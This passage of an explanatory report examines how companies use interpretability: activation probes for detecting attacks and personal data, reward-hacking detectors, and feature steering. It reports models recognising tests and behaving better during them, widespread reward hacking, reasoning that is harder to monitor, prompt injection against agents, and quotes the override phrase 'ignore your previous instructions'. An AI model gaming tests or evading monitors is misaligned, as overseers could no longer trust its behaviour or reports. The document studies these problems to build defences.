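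Genetic support suggests that changing a particular protein will affect the disease, but it doesn't explain every step in between. A company can profit from this partial knowledge without fully understanding how its drug works. Selling the knowledge itself is harder because much of the genetic evidence is in databases anyone can download, much as free software limited what the first AI vendors could charge for explanations. Biomarkers extracted from AI models might be easier to sell if only the seller has them.

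### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, compared AI with drugs in *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), an essay for *The New Yorker*. One of his examples is modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake and whose mechanism is unknown, according to its leaflet. He uses the term "intellectual debt" for finding out what works and leaving the reason for later. The term comes from "technical debt", the extra work programmers create for themselves when they choose a quick fix.

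Zittrain accepts that using a drug before anyone knows how it works can be sensible, since patients shouldn't have to wait for a theory. He worries about unexplained answers accumulating and interacting. If doctors don't know how two drugs work, they may have to learn from experience that combining them is dangerous. A hundred drugs form 4,950 possible pairs, far too many to test each in a trial. Machine learning produces unexplained answers much faster than medicine does and in many more fields, and one system's output can become another's input. He also fears that easy answers will draw money away from the basic research that could explain them.

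The evidence from medicine supports only part of this argument. Some gaps in understanding never seem to cause problems. Doctors could use benzquinamide against nausea while databases listed the wrong targets for it, because they knew from trials and experience what it did. Drug companies do have a reason to pay to learn how a drug works when not knowing leads to expensive failures. By the same logic, an AI developer should pay for interpretability if it can prevent a failed training run or find a fault faster than repeated testing would, but has much less reason to pay for an explanation of a model that already works well enough.

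Drugs and AI models also differ in how far testing can replace understanding. A drug has to pass trials for a stated use before it goes on sale, and the molecule then stays the same. Developers often update a language model, and customers use it for tasks nobody tested, so good results in one setting are weaker evidence about the next. This makes understanding more valuable for AI. But testing a model usually takes hours or days and harms nobody, whereas a drug trial can take years. An AI company can therefore do far more trial and error, which lowers the price it would pay for an explanation.

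Liability and patents affect who pays to learn how a product works. Drug makers can be sued over side effects, which gives them a reason to study the causes, while the law on harm caused by AI models is much less settled. A patent lets a drug company profit from a molecule without knowing how it works, and once a mechanism is public, competitors can look for other molecules that act on the same target. An AI developer can keep findings about its own model secret, so it may capture more of the benefit, but outsiders then learn nothing from them.

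The most important difference for safety is that a language model might recognise a test and behave better during it, which a drug can't do. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found signs that the model recognised some of its tests. More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem, so evidence from inside the model could be worth paying for even if it is expensive and imperfect.

Medicine has a partial parallel in treatments for diseases too rare for a normal trial. The FDA's draft *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (February 2026) covers therapies designed for very few patients. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains that developers must identify a specific abnormality, clearly connect it to the disease, and aim the therapy directly at the underlying cause. Jensen's *FDA unveils guidance for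 ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* (2026) reports that in October the agency proposed a related framework for gene therapies that treat different subsets of patients with the same disease.

In these cases, a company has to pay to understand how its treatment works because it can't run enough tests. It must still show that the treatment is safe and effective, and AGG's *New Frontier* notes that the February draft leaves the legal standards for this unchanged. The developer of a gene therapy can start from a known mutation, while someone who suspects an AI model of hiding its aims rarely has such a well-established cause.

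## Building a cheap classifier from a model's activations

A company can judge a probe, like any classifier, by its results, without knowing how it works. It can count how many harmful messages the probe catches and how many harmless ones it flags, and compare its cost with that of other methods. This makes probes the easiest product of interpretability research to test commercially. Google uses them in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the Japanese internet company Rakuten uses them to filter personal data.

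The usual alternative to a probe is an LLM judge, which processes every message a second time. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost of a service if the judge is about as capable as the model it checks. A probe avoids most of this expense by reusing the model's activations.

### Collecting data and training

Engineers first choose which layers to use. The Google DeepMind team that built the Gemini probes used a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's classifiers of January 2026 use every layer, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). Activations from one layer take up little storage, so DeepMind's team could save them once and try many probe designs on them. Saving every layer would make the files dozens of times larger.

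The engineers also need labelled examples. DeepMind used a small training set of 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 harmless prompts, and 41 conversations that begin innocently and become malicious. Security experts selected and labelled the short attacks. Attacks are hard to distinguish from legitimate requests because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. A student preparing for an exam, for example, may ask how a famous break-in worked. A company with no labels could use the less accurate neuron detectors that Shone and Dunlap tested.

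Training then adjusts the probe to reduce the penalty

$$-\bigl[\ell \log p + (1-\ell)\log(1-p)\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt, and $p$ is the probability that the probe assigns to an attack. The penalty is small when $p$ is close to $\ell$ and grows quickly when the probe is confidently wrong. Training starts from random weights, and two probes of the same design can perform quite differently because of this. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes of each design and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. This helped a little, but the choice of design made more than ten times as much difference.

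### Combining the scores of many tokens

A model produces one activation per token, but the company usually wants one decision per message. The simplest solution is to average. If $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and the message has $n$ tokens, a mean probe computes

$$s_{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

and turns this score into a probability with $p = \sigma(s + b)$.

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens can hide a short harmful request in a long document. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens contain a harmful request and each scores 8, while every other token scores −2. In a 40-token message, the average is 3, and the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −2, and the probe misses the request.

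An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. In DeepMind's version, a small neural network first turns each activation $h_j$ into a shorter list of numbers $y_j$. The probe then computes

$$s_{attn} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}.$$

The learned list $v$ gives each token a score, and $q$ sets how much that token counts. (DeepMind's probes have several pairs of $q$ and $v$, called heads, and add up the results.) Suppose each harmful token in the example counts about 3,000 ($e^8$) times as much as a harmless token. The short message then scores almost 8. But in the long prompt, the 20 harmful tokens have only about 6% of the total weight, so the score drops to −1.4.

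A maximum-of-rolling-means probe examines a few tokens at a time. For a window of ten tokens ending at token $t$, it computes

$$r_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}, \qquad s_{roll} = \max_t r_t.$$

At least one window in the example contains only harmful tokens, so the prompt scores 8 regardless of its length. But a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of windows, and one harmless window with a high score is enough to cause a false alarm. Another of DeepMind's probes took the maximum over individual tokens and flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens first makes the probe less sensitive to a single odd token.

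### Setting the threshold

The probe outputs a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a message counts as an attack. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on their validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about security. Attacks are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts would affect many users.

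Researchers often report AUROC instead, which requires no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), by a researcher at Alibaba's cloud business, shows that a probe with a good AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. In one test, a probe had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in the data it read. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new data.

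This test was hard because it counted ten attempts at each task together. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The test also had only 38 positive cases, slightly fewer than the 40 Gao had decided in advance were needed for a firm conclusion. In two of Gao's three other tests, probes substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates.

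A strict threshold also requires a lot of harmless examples. If a company sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless examples, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than $\alpha$, it needs

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

This comes to 59 examples for a limit of 5% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. DeepMind had 8,283 harmless short prompts for this, but a small company monitoring an unusual task might not have enough. The guarantee also holds only while new messages resemble the examples.

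### How the Gemini probes performed

DeepMind's team compared its probes with three Gemini models prompted to act as judges. The team made some of the test prompts very long by placing a request before, after or between whole code repositories. The probes were trained only on short prompts and conversations. The table gives the results for three probes and two of the judges. The "selected probe" is the maximum-of-rolling-means design that the team chose.

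| | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Conversation attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.05% | 11.4% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 14.1% | 2.04% |
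| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 2.21% |

A better way of combining scores accounts for almost all of the very large improvement on long attacks. The comparison may slightly understate how well the mean probe can perform, because the team had tuned its training settings for larger probes. On some public datasets, its linear probe did clearly worse than the logistic regression that other researchers had trained on the same model. But even with better training, averaging the scores would still dilute the signal from a short request.

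Another solution was to train an attention probe directly on long prompts. This reduced its miss rate on long attacks to 1.3% and its weighted error to 2.38%, slightly better than the selected probe, but training took 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues report that the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as language models, but their claim that it also performs better is less secure. The probe beats the smallest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but has a slightly higher weighted error than Flash and Pro, and the margins of uncertainty are wide. The ranking also depends on the weights. With an earlier weight of 1 for missed attacks, the same design had an error of 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The team raised the weight to 5 because the earlier setting led to very high miss rates. A company might therefore prefer the probe if it worries mostly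 about annoying its users with false alarms, or Flash if it worries mostly about missed attacks.

### Rare attacks and the second stage

When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and uses a probe that misses 8.6% of attacks and flags 0.7% of harmless prompts. The probe catches about 91 attacks but also flags about 7,000 harmless prompts. A company that blocked every flagged prompt would turn away about 77 harmless ones for each attack it stopped.

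The company can instead send the 7,090 or so flagged prompts to an LLM judge, which is far cheaper than having it read a million. If the judge has Flash's error rates on short prompts and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, about 84 attacks and 21 false alarms would remain, so about 80% of the final list would be real attacks. This is probably too optimistic, because the harmless prompts that the probe flags are likely to look suspicious to the judge too. Flash flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions. At that rate, nearly 1,000 false alarms would remain, and real attacks would make up about 8% of the list. The company would have to measure this share on its own traffic before deciding whether to block users automatically.

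DeepMind's version uses two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1,\\ \text{ask the LLM judge} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2,\\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2.\end{cases}$$

Kramár and colleagues report that deferring 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. They also report that such a combination can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The combination helps because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. The probe flagged fewer harmless security questions and missed fewer long attacks, so on some prompts trusting a confident probe works better than deferring to Flash. The uncertainty ranges overlap here too, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

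In a 2025 Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built a similar system by combining a probe with an LLM classifier. According to Kramár and colleagues, it kept most of the LLM's performance for little more than it cost to run the probe alone. The probe took a running average of its token scores and used the highest value that average reached. In a second Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied probes to requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, these probes check the model's answer as well as the user's message, whereas DeepMind's check only the message. Checking both should help when a question is ambiguous but the answer is plainly dangerous.

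### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the filter the two companies built. The filter had to work on real messages in English and Japanese, but for privacy reasons the engineers could train it only on invented examples.

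The probes use the activations of a "sidecar", a smaller model (here Llama 3.1 8B) that runs alongside the model that answers the user. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on one of the sidecar's middle layers. For each token, a classifier uses the active features to predict whether the token belongs to one of the four kinds of personal data.

Goodfire measured the result with the F1 score,

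$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged items that really are personal data and $R$ is the share of personal data that the filter flags. The probe scored 96%. When Goodfire simply prompted the same Llama model to do the job, it scored 51%. Larger LLM judges did about as well as the probe but cost much more, from about 10 times as much for GPT-5 Mini to 500 times for Claude Opus 4.1.

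These savings are much smaller than DeepMind's, presumably because Rakuten has to run an extra model to get the activations. But a sidecar lets a firm use probes even if it rents its main model and can't access that model's activations. This works for detecting facts about the text, such as whether it contains an address, but it wouldn't work for questions about the main model's reasoning, since the sidecar is a different model.

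The jump from 51% to 96% shows that prompting a small model is a poor way to use what it has learned. But the probe did not beat the more important baseline, a small model called DeBERTa that Goodfire fine-tuned, or trained further, for this one task. DeBERTa found as many items as the probe when Goodfire required exact boundaries and more when it accepted partial matches, and it is considerably smaller than Llama.

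A theoretical point in Gao's paper helps explain how a text classifier could do so well. A model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no information about the message that isn't in the text. With unlimited examples and computing power, a classifier that reads the text could always match a probe. The probe's advantage is practical, because the larger model has already done much of the computation needed to extract useful information.

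Goodfire argues that a probe is easier to extend than a fine-tuned classifier. To detect a new kind of data, the classifier's owner has to either retrain it without damaging its existing abilities or run a second one beside it. With a sidecar already running, Rakuten could add another probe at almost no extra cost and leave the others unchanged. This is a reasonable argument for companies that need to detect dozens of kinds of data, though it doesn't help a company that needs to detect only one.

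Rakuten did deploy the filter, which makes it one of the few clear cases of an outside company using a product of interpretability research.

### Whether a sparse autoencoder helps

Goodfire's probes on sparse-autoencoder features found more personal data in real messages than its probes on raw activations. This surprised the company, because most earlier research pointed the other way. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), for example, tested sparse autoencoders on 113 tasks and found no advantage. Smith and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, found that probes on sparse-autoencoder features perform worse under distribution shift, and announced that their team was giving sparse-autoencoder research a lower priority.

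Goodfire suggests several reasons for its different result. The shift from invented to real messages may be larger than those earlier studies tested. Its sparse autoencoder had a smaller dictionary relative to the model than most, which may have kept it from splitting concepts too finely. Goodfire also classified single tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts. Finally, many of its messages were in Japanese, which Llama handles less well. The language clearly mattered, because the advantage disappeared when Goodfire tested English alone. One success under such specific conditions is a reason to test a sparse autoencoder on a similar task, but a company should try a plain probe first.

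Another possible advantage of sparse autoencoders is that people can read their features. Spanioli and David (2026) use this in *GATEWATCH*, which turns a probe into a short logical rule. Such a rule might flag a message if feature A or B is active and feature C is not. Across 24 tasks, rules with an average of 3.8 features were right 80.49% of the time, against 81.66% for probes that used all of one layer's roughly 16,000 features.

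The difference is small only because the short rules could use features from any layer and any token, while the full probes used only the last token at one layer. Under the same restriction, short rules did 7.64 percentage points worse. The best probes on raw activations were even more accurate, but nobody can read their rules. A buyer who chooses a readable rule would therefore lose some accuracy, which may be worthwhile if an auditor has to approve the rule.

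The rules also barely slow the model. When Spanioli and David ran 1,000 at once, the model kept 97–98% of its normal speed. This supports Goodfire's argument that probes are most useful in large numbers.

### Detecting reward hacking

Probes could be more valuable for monitoring the model itself. A model is reward hacking when it scores well on a task by a shortcut its designers did not want, such as finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three common tests for AI agents. Goodfire defines reward hacking broadly, with examples including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so the figures cover more than outright sabotage.

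The researchers found a direction associated with this behaviour by subtracting one average from another:

$$d = \bar{h}_{hack} - \bar{h}_{honest}.$$

Here $\bar{h}_{hack}$ is the average activation on simple, invented examples of cheating code, and $\bar{h}_{honest}$ is the average on code that does not cheat. Searching ordinary web text for the passages that activate the direction most helps show what it represents. One passage was about manufacturers designing processors to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Neither is an example of cheating code, so the direction seems to represent something more general than the training examples.

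Goodfire says its probes catch cheating that LLM judges miss when reading a model's written reasoning, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. The result is also hard to measure, because researchers need an independent way to establish that the model cheated when the judge found nothing wrong.

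Such a probe is still worth having because a judge depends on what the model writes. Lindsey cites a report from OpenAI that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. No real judge can reliably work out from the full text what the model was computing, though an ideal judge could in principle.

The likely customers are developers training their own models. Goodfire suggests that they could pause a training run when a probe detects cheating, or use the probe's alerts to find impossible tasks and broken tests that encourage it. Fixing a broken test saves money whether or not the developer cares about safety, so this use could serve both commercial and safety goals. Developers could also use the probe to reward a model, but this carries its own risks.

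### Keeping a probe accurate

A probe that works at launch can fail later because users send different messages. In DeepMind's study, the selected probe performed well on long prompts but missed 26% of attacks that developed over a conversation, about twice as many as Flash. The training set contained only 41 such conversations. More examples might help, but a company has to discover the gap first, and paying people to keep finding and labelling new cases can make a cheap probe expensive.

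The probe may also have learned a shortcut. For example, if most attacks in the training data mention a particular programming language, it may flag the language instead of the attack and still score very well on similar test data. Spanioli and David found that their readable rules exposed similar shortcuts in datasets, which would have been hard to notice in a long list of weights.

Updating a model can also make its probe unreliable. The probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and further training can change how that model represents the same text. The old probe still produces a score, but the score may no longer mean the same thing. The company can keep its labelled messages, but it has to run them through the new model, retrain the probe, and set and test the threshold again. Developers such as Google, which release new models often, have to repeat this work regularly.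 Rakuten can avoid it as long as it keeps the same sidecar, even if it replaces the model that answers its users.

Neither probes nor LLM judges reliably stop people who try to evade them, so companies also need other safeguards, such as acting against accounts that repeatedly misuse a service.

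## Steering a model through its internal features

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. With steering, a company can alter a model's behaviour without retraining it or adding to its prompt. Goodfire built its first product for developers around steering. In published tests, though, steering with features has usually worked less well than prompting.

### Choosing a direction and a strength

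Steering adds a concept's direction $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The software usually does this at every token, and the later layers then work with $h'$ as if the model had computed it normally.

An engineer can take the steering vector $v$ from a sparse autoencoder, calculate it as a difference of averages (as Goodfire did for reward hacking), or train it on examples of the answers the company wants. The first method requires no examples but requires a correct label for the feature.

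Choosing the steering strength $\alpha$ is harder, because a strength that works for one prompt can fail for another. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) used one feature in layer 15 to try to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, keep referring to the Eiffel Tower. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, but at 11 it produced repetitive nonsense. When Louapre asked for ideas for starting a business, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and the model clearly mentioned the tower only at 11.

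The size of $h$ explains part of this. A typical activation at that layer has a length of about 15. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $h$. The next layer rescales whatever it receives to a standard length, so adding $v$ shrinks everything else, and the original content keeps only

$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{15^2 + \alpha^2}}$$

of its former size. At $\alpha = 1$ this is 99.8%, and the added direction is too small for the later layers to respond much. At $\alpha = 8$ it is 88%. At $\alpha = 50$ it is 29%, and the model has lost much of its information about the question and about what it has written so far. At very high strengths, Louapre's model wrote little but the letter E.

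The model also reads its own words. Once it has written "Eiffel", the feature may already be active at the next token, and adding $\alpha v$ pushes it higher still. Clamping avoids this by holding the feature at a fixed level. If $z$ is the feature's current strength, the operation becomes

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z)\,v.$$

In Louapre's tests, clamping produced more mentions of the tower without making the text worse, though it doesn't help with every model.

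Steering can make an answer inaccurate even when the text still reads well. In Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, researchers asked a larger model about the Andromeda galaxy while strengthening a feature for pirate speech. Goodfire measures strength on a different scale from Louapre, so the numbers aren't comparable. At 0.4 a few pirate expressions appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong, and some quantities were given in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong, but the LLM judge still gave the answer a high score because Goodfire had asked it to grade coherence and pirate style, not accuracy.

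Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, blames the narrow working range on steering in straight lines. In *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explains that models arrange some concepts along curves. The days of the week, for example, form a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1 and the days are evenly spaced, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. Such an activation rarely or never occurs in normal use, so the model's response to it is unpredictable. Balsam says that following the curve works far better, and that Goodfire has used this to control the number of blades in propeller-shaped proteins.

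This is a convincing account of steering between alternatives such as days, but it may not explain the pirate example, where the style may simply have crowded out the facts.

### Golden Gate Claude, Ember and Clarity

In May 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had clamped the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high level. This was the public's first well-known chance to try a steered model. People shared its conversations widely, and Anthropic shut it down after 24 hours. Louapre reports that Anthropic's researchers used strengths 5 to 10 times the highest level they had observed for a feature. On Llama, strengths in that range almost always produced nonsense. Louapre could not explain the difference, but suggests that Claude's larger size or an unusually good feature might have helped. The demonstration was therefore a poor guide to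 how well steering would work on models that customers could download.

Goodfire launched Ember, a paid service, in December 2024. It ran Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on Goodfire's computers, with a feature dictionary for each model. Developers could search for features by name or find the ones that distinguished two sets of conversations. They could also describe the behaviour they wanted in a short prompt and let a function called Auto Steer choose the features and strengths. Ember could also apply steering conditionally. In Goodfire's example, it strengthened the model's refusal feature when it detected signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.

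Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* lists beta prices of $0.18 per million tokens for the smaller model and $0.88 for the larger one. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles, gives later prices of $0.35 and $1.90, and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute per organisation. A customer that used the larger model continuously at this limit for a year would have paid about $50,000 at the later price. Unless Goodfire raised the limit for big customers, it would have needed a very large number of customers to build a large business on Ember's fees.

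At launch, Goodfire named three organisations already using Ember: Rakuten; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour; and Haize Labs, which looks for ways to make models fail. Goodfire called them partners and did not say whether they paid. More than 200 researchers in 15 countries had used Goodfire's tools at a hackathon the month before. In April 2025, Goodfire began using the name Ember for a broader platform, and it has since withdrawn the original service.

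Guide Labs, another interpretability company, designs its model to be interpretable instead of training a dictionary for an existing model. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) introduces a model that can link each token it generates to concepts people understand, to the prompt and to its training data. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes adding, removing and combining these concepts while the model runs. In June 2026 the company built a platform called Clarity on this model and opened it as an invitation-only research preview (Plant and Guo, *Introducing Clarity*, 2026).

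This approach could avoid the problem of mislabelled features, but a customer has to replace its current model to use it. Guide Labs says Steerling performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data, which is good for the amount of training but well below the best models of 2026. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such models become both easier to interpret and more capable as they grow. If this continues at much larger sizes, customers would lose less performance by switching.

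### Tests against prompts and fine-tuning

The most influential comparison is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They tried to make two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, bring a given concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. For each of two layers in each model, they used 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing sparse-autoencoder features. An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

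$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept.

The table averages the results over the two layers of each model. The last column shows how well the method recognised the concept in text, measured by AUROC.

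| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Recognising the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
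| Probe direction | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Sparse autoencoders scored very low, with an average of 0.17. An answer with no zero on any criterion scores at least 1, so at least 83% of the answers got a zero on one or more criteria. Prompting improved a lot from the smaller model to the larger one, while feature steering hardly changed. Two small models aren't enough to establish a trend, but larger models generally follow instructions better, so the gap between prompting and feature steering may well be wider for the models that companies use now.

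LoReFT changes activations, as steering does, but it learns the change from training examples. It scored better than LoRA, so the weakness seems to be in the directions that sparse autoencoders supply rather than in changing activations. But a buyer who has to collect examples and train on them loses one of steering's main attractions, which was the ability to pick a feature from a list and use it immediately.

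Probes were excellent at recognising concepts but almost useless for steering. This can happen when, for example, an activation has two numbers, $h = (s + n,\; n)$, where $s$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best probe is $w = (1, -1)$, because the noise cancels and $w \cdot h = s$. But the model represents the concept along $(1, 0)$, so adding $w$ would strengthen the concept and also change the second number, which is unrelated to it. A company therefore can't assume that a good probe will also steer the model well.

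Louapre, like AxBench, found that prompting scored higher than steering. On 400 instructions, an ordinary prompt to mention the Eiffel Tower scored 1.67 by the same formula, and the steered model scored 0.44. Clamping, less random word choice and a penalty for repeating words then improved the steered model. Steering as many as eight features at once added very little, and prompting still scored higher.

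Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of the automatic labels were poor, a problem Wu and colleagues had acknowledged. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag each post by topic. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and on few in other posts. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

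Features chosen this way steered the 9B model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench on several of the sites, a large improvement. They also introduced the concept almost as reliably as prompts did, but prompts scored better overall. The result shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but the selection favoured popular topics with an easily identified feature, so it doesn't show that a customer will find one for a particular need. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

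These tests mostly measure whether a model mentions a topic, which few companies want to pay for. Companies are more likely to care about tone, language or refusing dangerous requests, and the ranking could be different for those. The judges also make mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly included the concept but that the judge scored zero for it, whereas the judge in Goodfire's pirate test was too generous. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse the result for prompting.

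### Reasons to steer instead of prompting

The most common argument for steering is that it lets developers adjust a model's traits by degrees. Contrary Research gives the example of a developer who wants a model to be "70% friendly, 50% concise, and 80% professional", which a prompt can't express precisely. In practice, traits may change abruptly. The pirate style went from a few expressions to a complete change between settings of 0.4 and 0.5, and Louapre also found a sudden threshold. The right setting also depended on the question, so "70% friendly" might mean something different in every conversation.

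Steering also takes up no space in the prompt, but this rarely saves much money. Louapre's instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower is about 50 words long, or perhaps 60 tokens. Adding it to a million requests would have cost about $114 at Ember's later price for the larger model. A company with many pages of instructions would save more, but it would need to find features that replace all of those instructions.

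A better reason for steering is that users can't remove it by giving the model new instructions. Someone who writes "ignore your previous instructions" may defeat a prompt, but the software keeps adding $\alpha v$ at every token whatever the user writes. The protection is incomplete because the user's words also change the activations and can counteract the added direction. AxBench tested steering with ordinary instructions, not attempts to undo it, so its scores may understate steering's value to a company that expects attacks. Goodfire says that its conditional refusal feature made Llama much harder to jailbreak without affecting performance, speed or cost. A buyer would also want to know how often the feature made the model refuse harmless requests.

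Steering may be better suited to image models than to text models. In May 2025 Goodfire released Paint with Ember, which divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid and lets people paint a concept directly onto part of it. Exact positions are hard to describe in words, so steering here gives users control over placement that a text prompt doesn't.

Firms that rent a closed model usually can't steer it, and firms that relied on Ember could choose between only two Llama models. A sidecar like Rakuten's doesn't help, because steering has to change the model that writes the answer. Steering directions, like probes, also have to be remade for each new model.

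Goodfire's researchers found that adjusting one feature was normally enough to encourage a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often required suppressing several features with similar meanings. They suspect that later layers can restore what was lost by suppressing a single feature. This is a problem for companies that mainly want to stop a model from doing something.

There is also some evidence that steering and prompting do much the same thing. In Latent.Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), Mark Bissell of Goodfire describes research that converts between the two. The researchers could use steering experiments to predict how many examples of bad behaviour a prompt would need to jailbreak the model. If the conversion works for most behaviours, steering would rarely achieve anything that a long enough prompt could not.

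### Whether steering found paying users

Steering was a natural first product because researchers already used it to check their labels for features. If amplifying a supposed pirate feature makes a model talk like a pirate, the label is probably right. Offering this test as a service required only a dictionary of features and a website, not a customer's private data. The results were also easy to see and fun to share, unlike a probe's error rates. But buyers want a model to do a job well, and steering can confirm a feature's label even if the rest of the answer gets worse.

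Goodfire charged for Ember by the token, so some developers probably paid for it. But none of the organisations that Goodfire named is known to have used steering in a finished product. Rakuten, one of Ember's first partners, later put Goodfire's technology into daily use, but as a filter for personal data rather than for steering.

Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, told Latent.Space in February 2026 that steering in the company's first interface "still fell short" of prompting and fine-tuning. Deng still expected quick ways of adapting a model to be valuable, but said it wasn't clear what the product would be. Because Goodfire had an incentive to present its technology favorably, Deng's assessment is strong evidence that steering text models did not find a substantial market. The age of the Llama models may also have contributed to Ember's retirement.

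The technical limits may not be permanent. In the same interview, Bissell steered Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights, into using Gen Z slang while it searched a large program for a bug. The model could still use its software tools. Balsam describes a more practical case. When asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive because everyone else has had eight, several models consistently said yes. A Goodfire researcher found a neuron that responded to the number of drinks, but too weakly. Strengthening the neuron's response corrected the answer, and Balsam reports no side effects.

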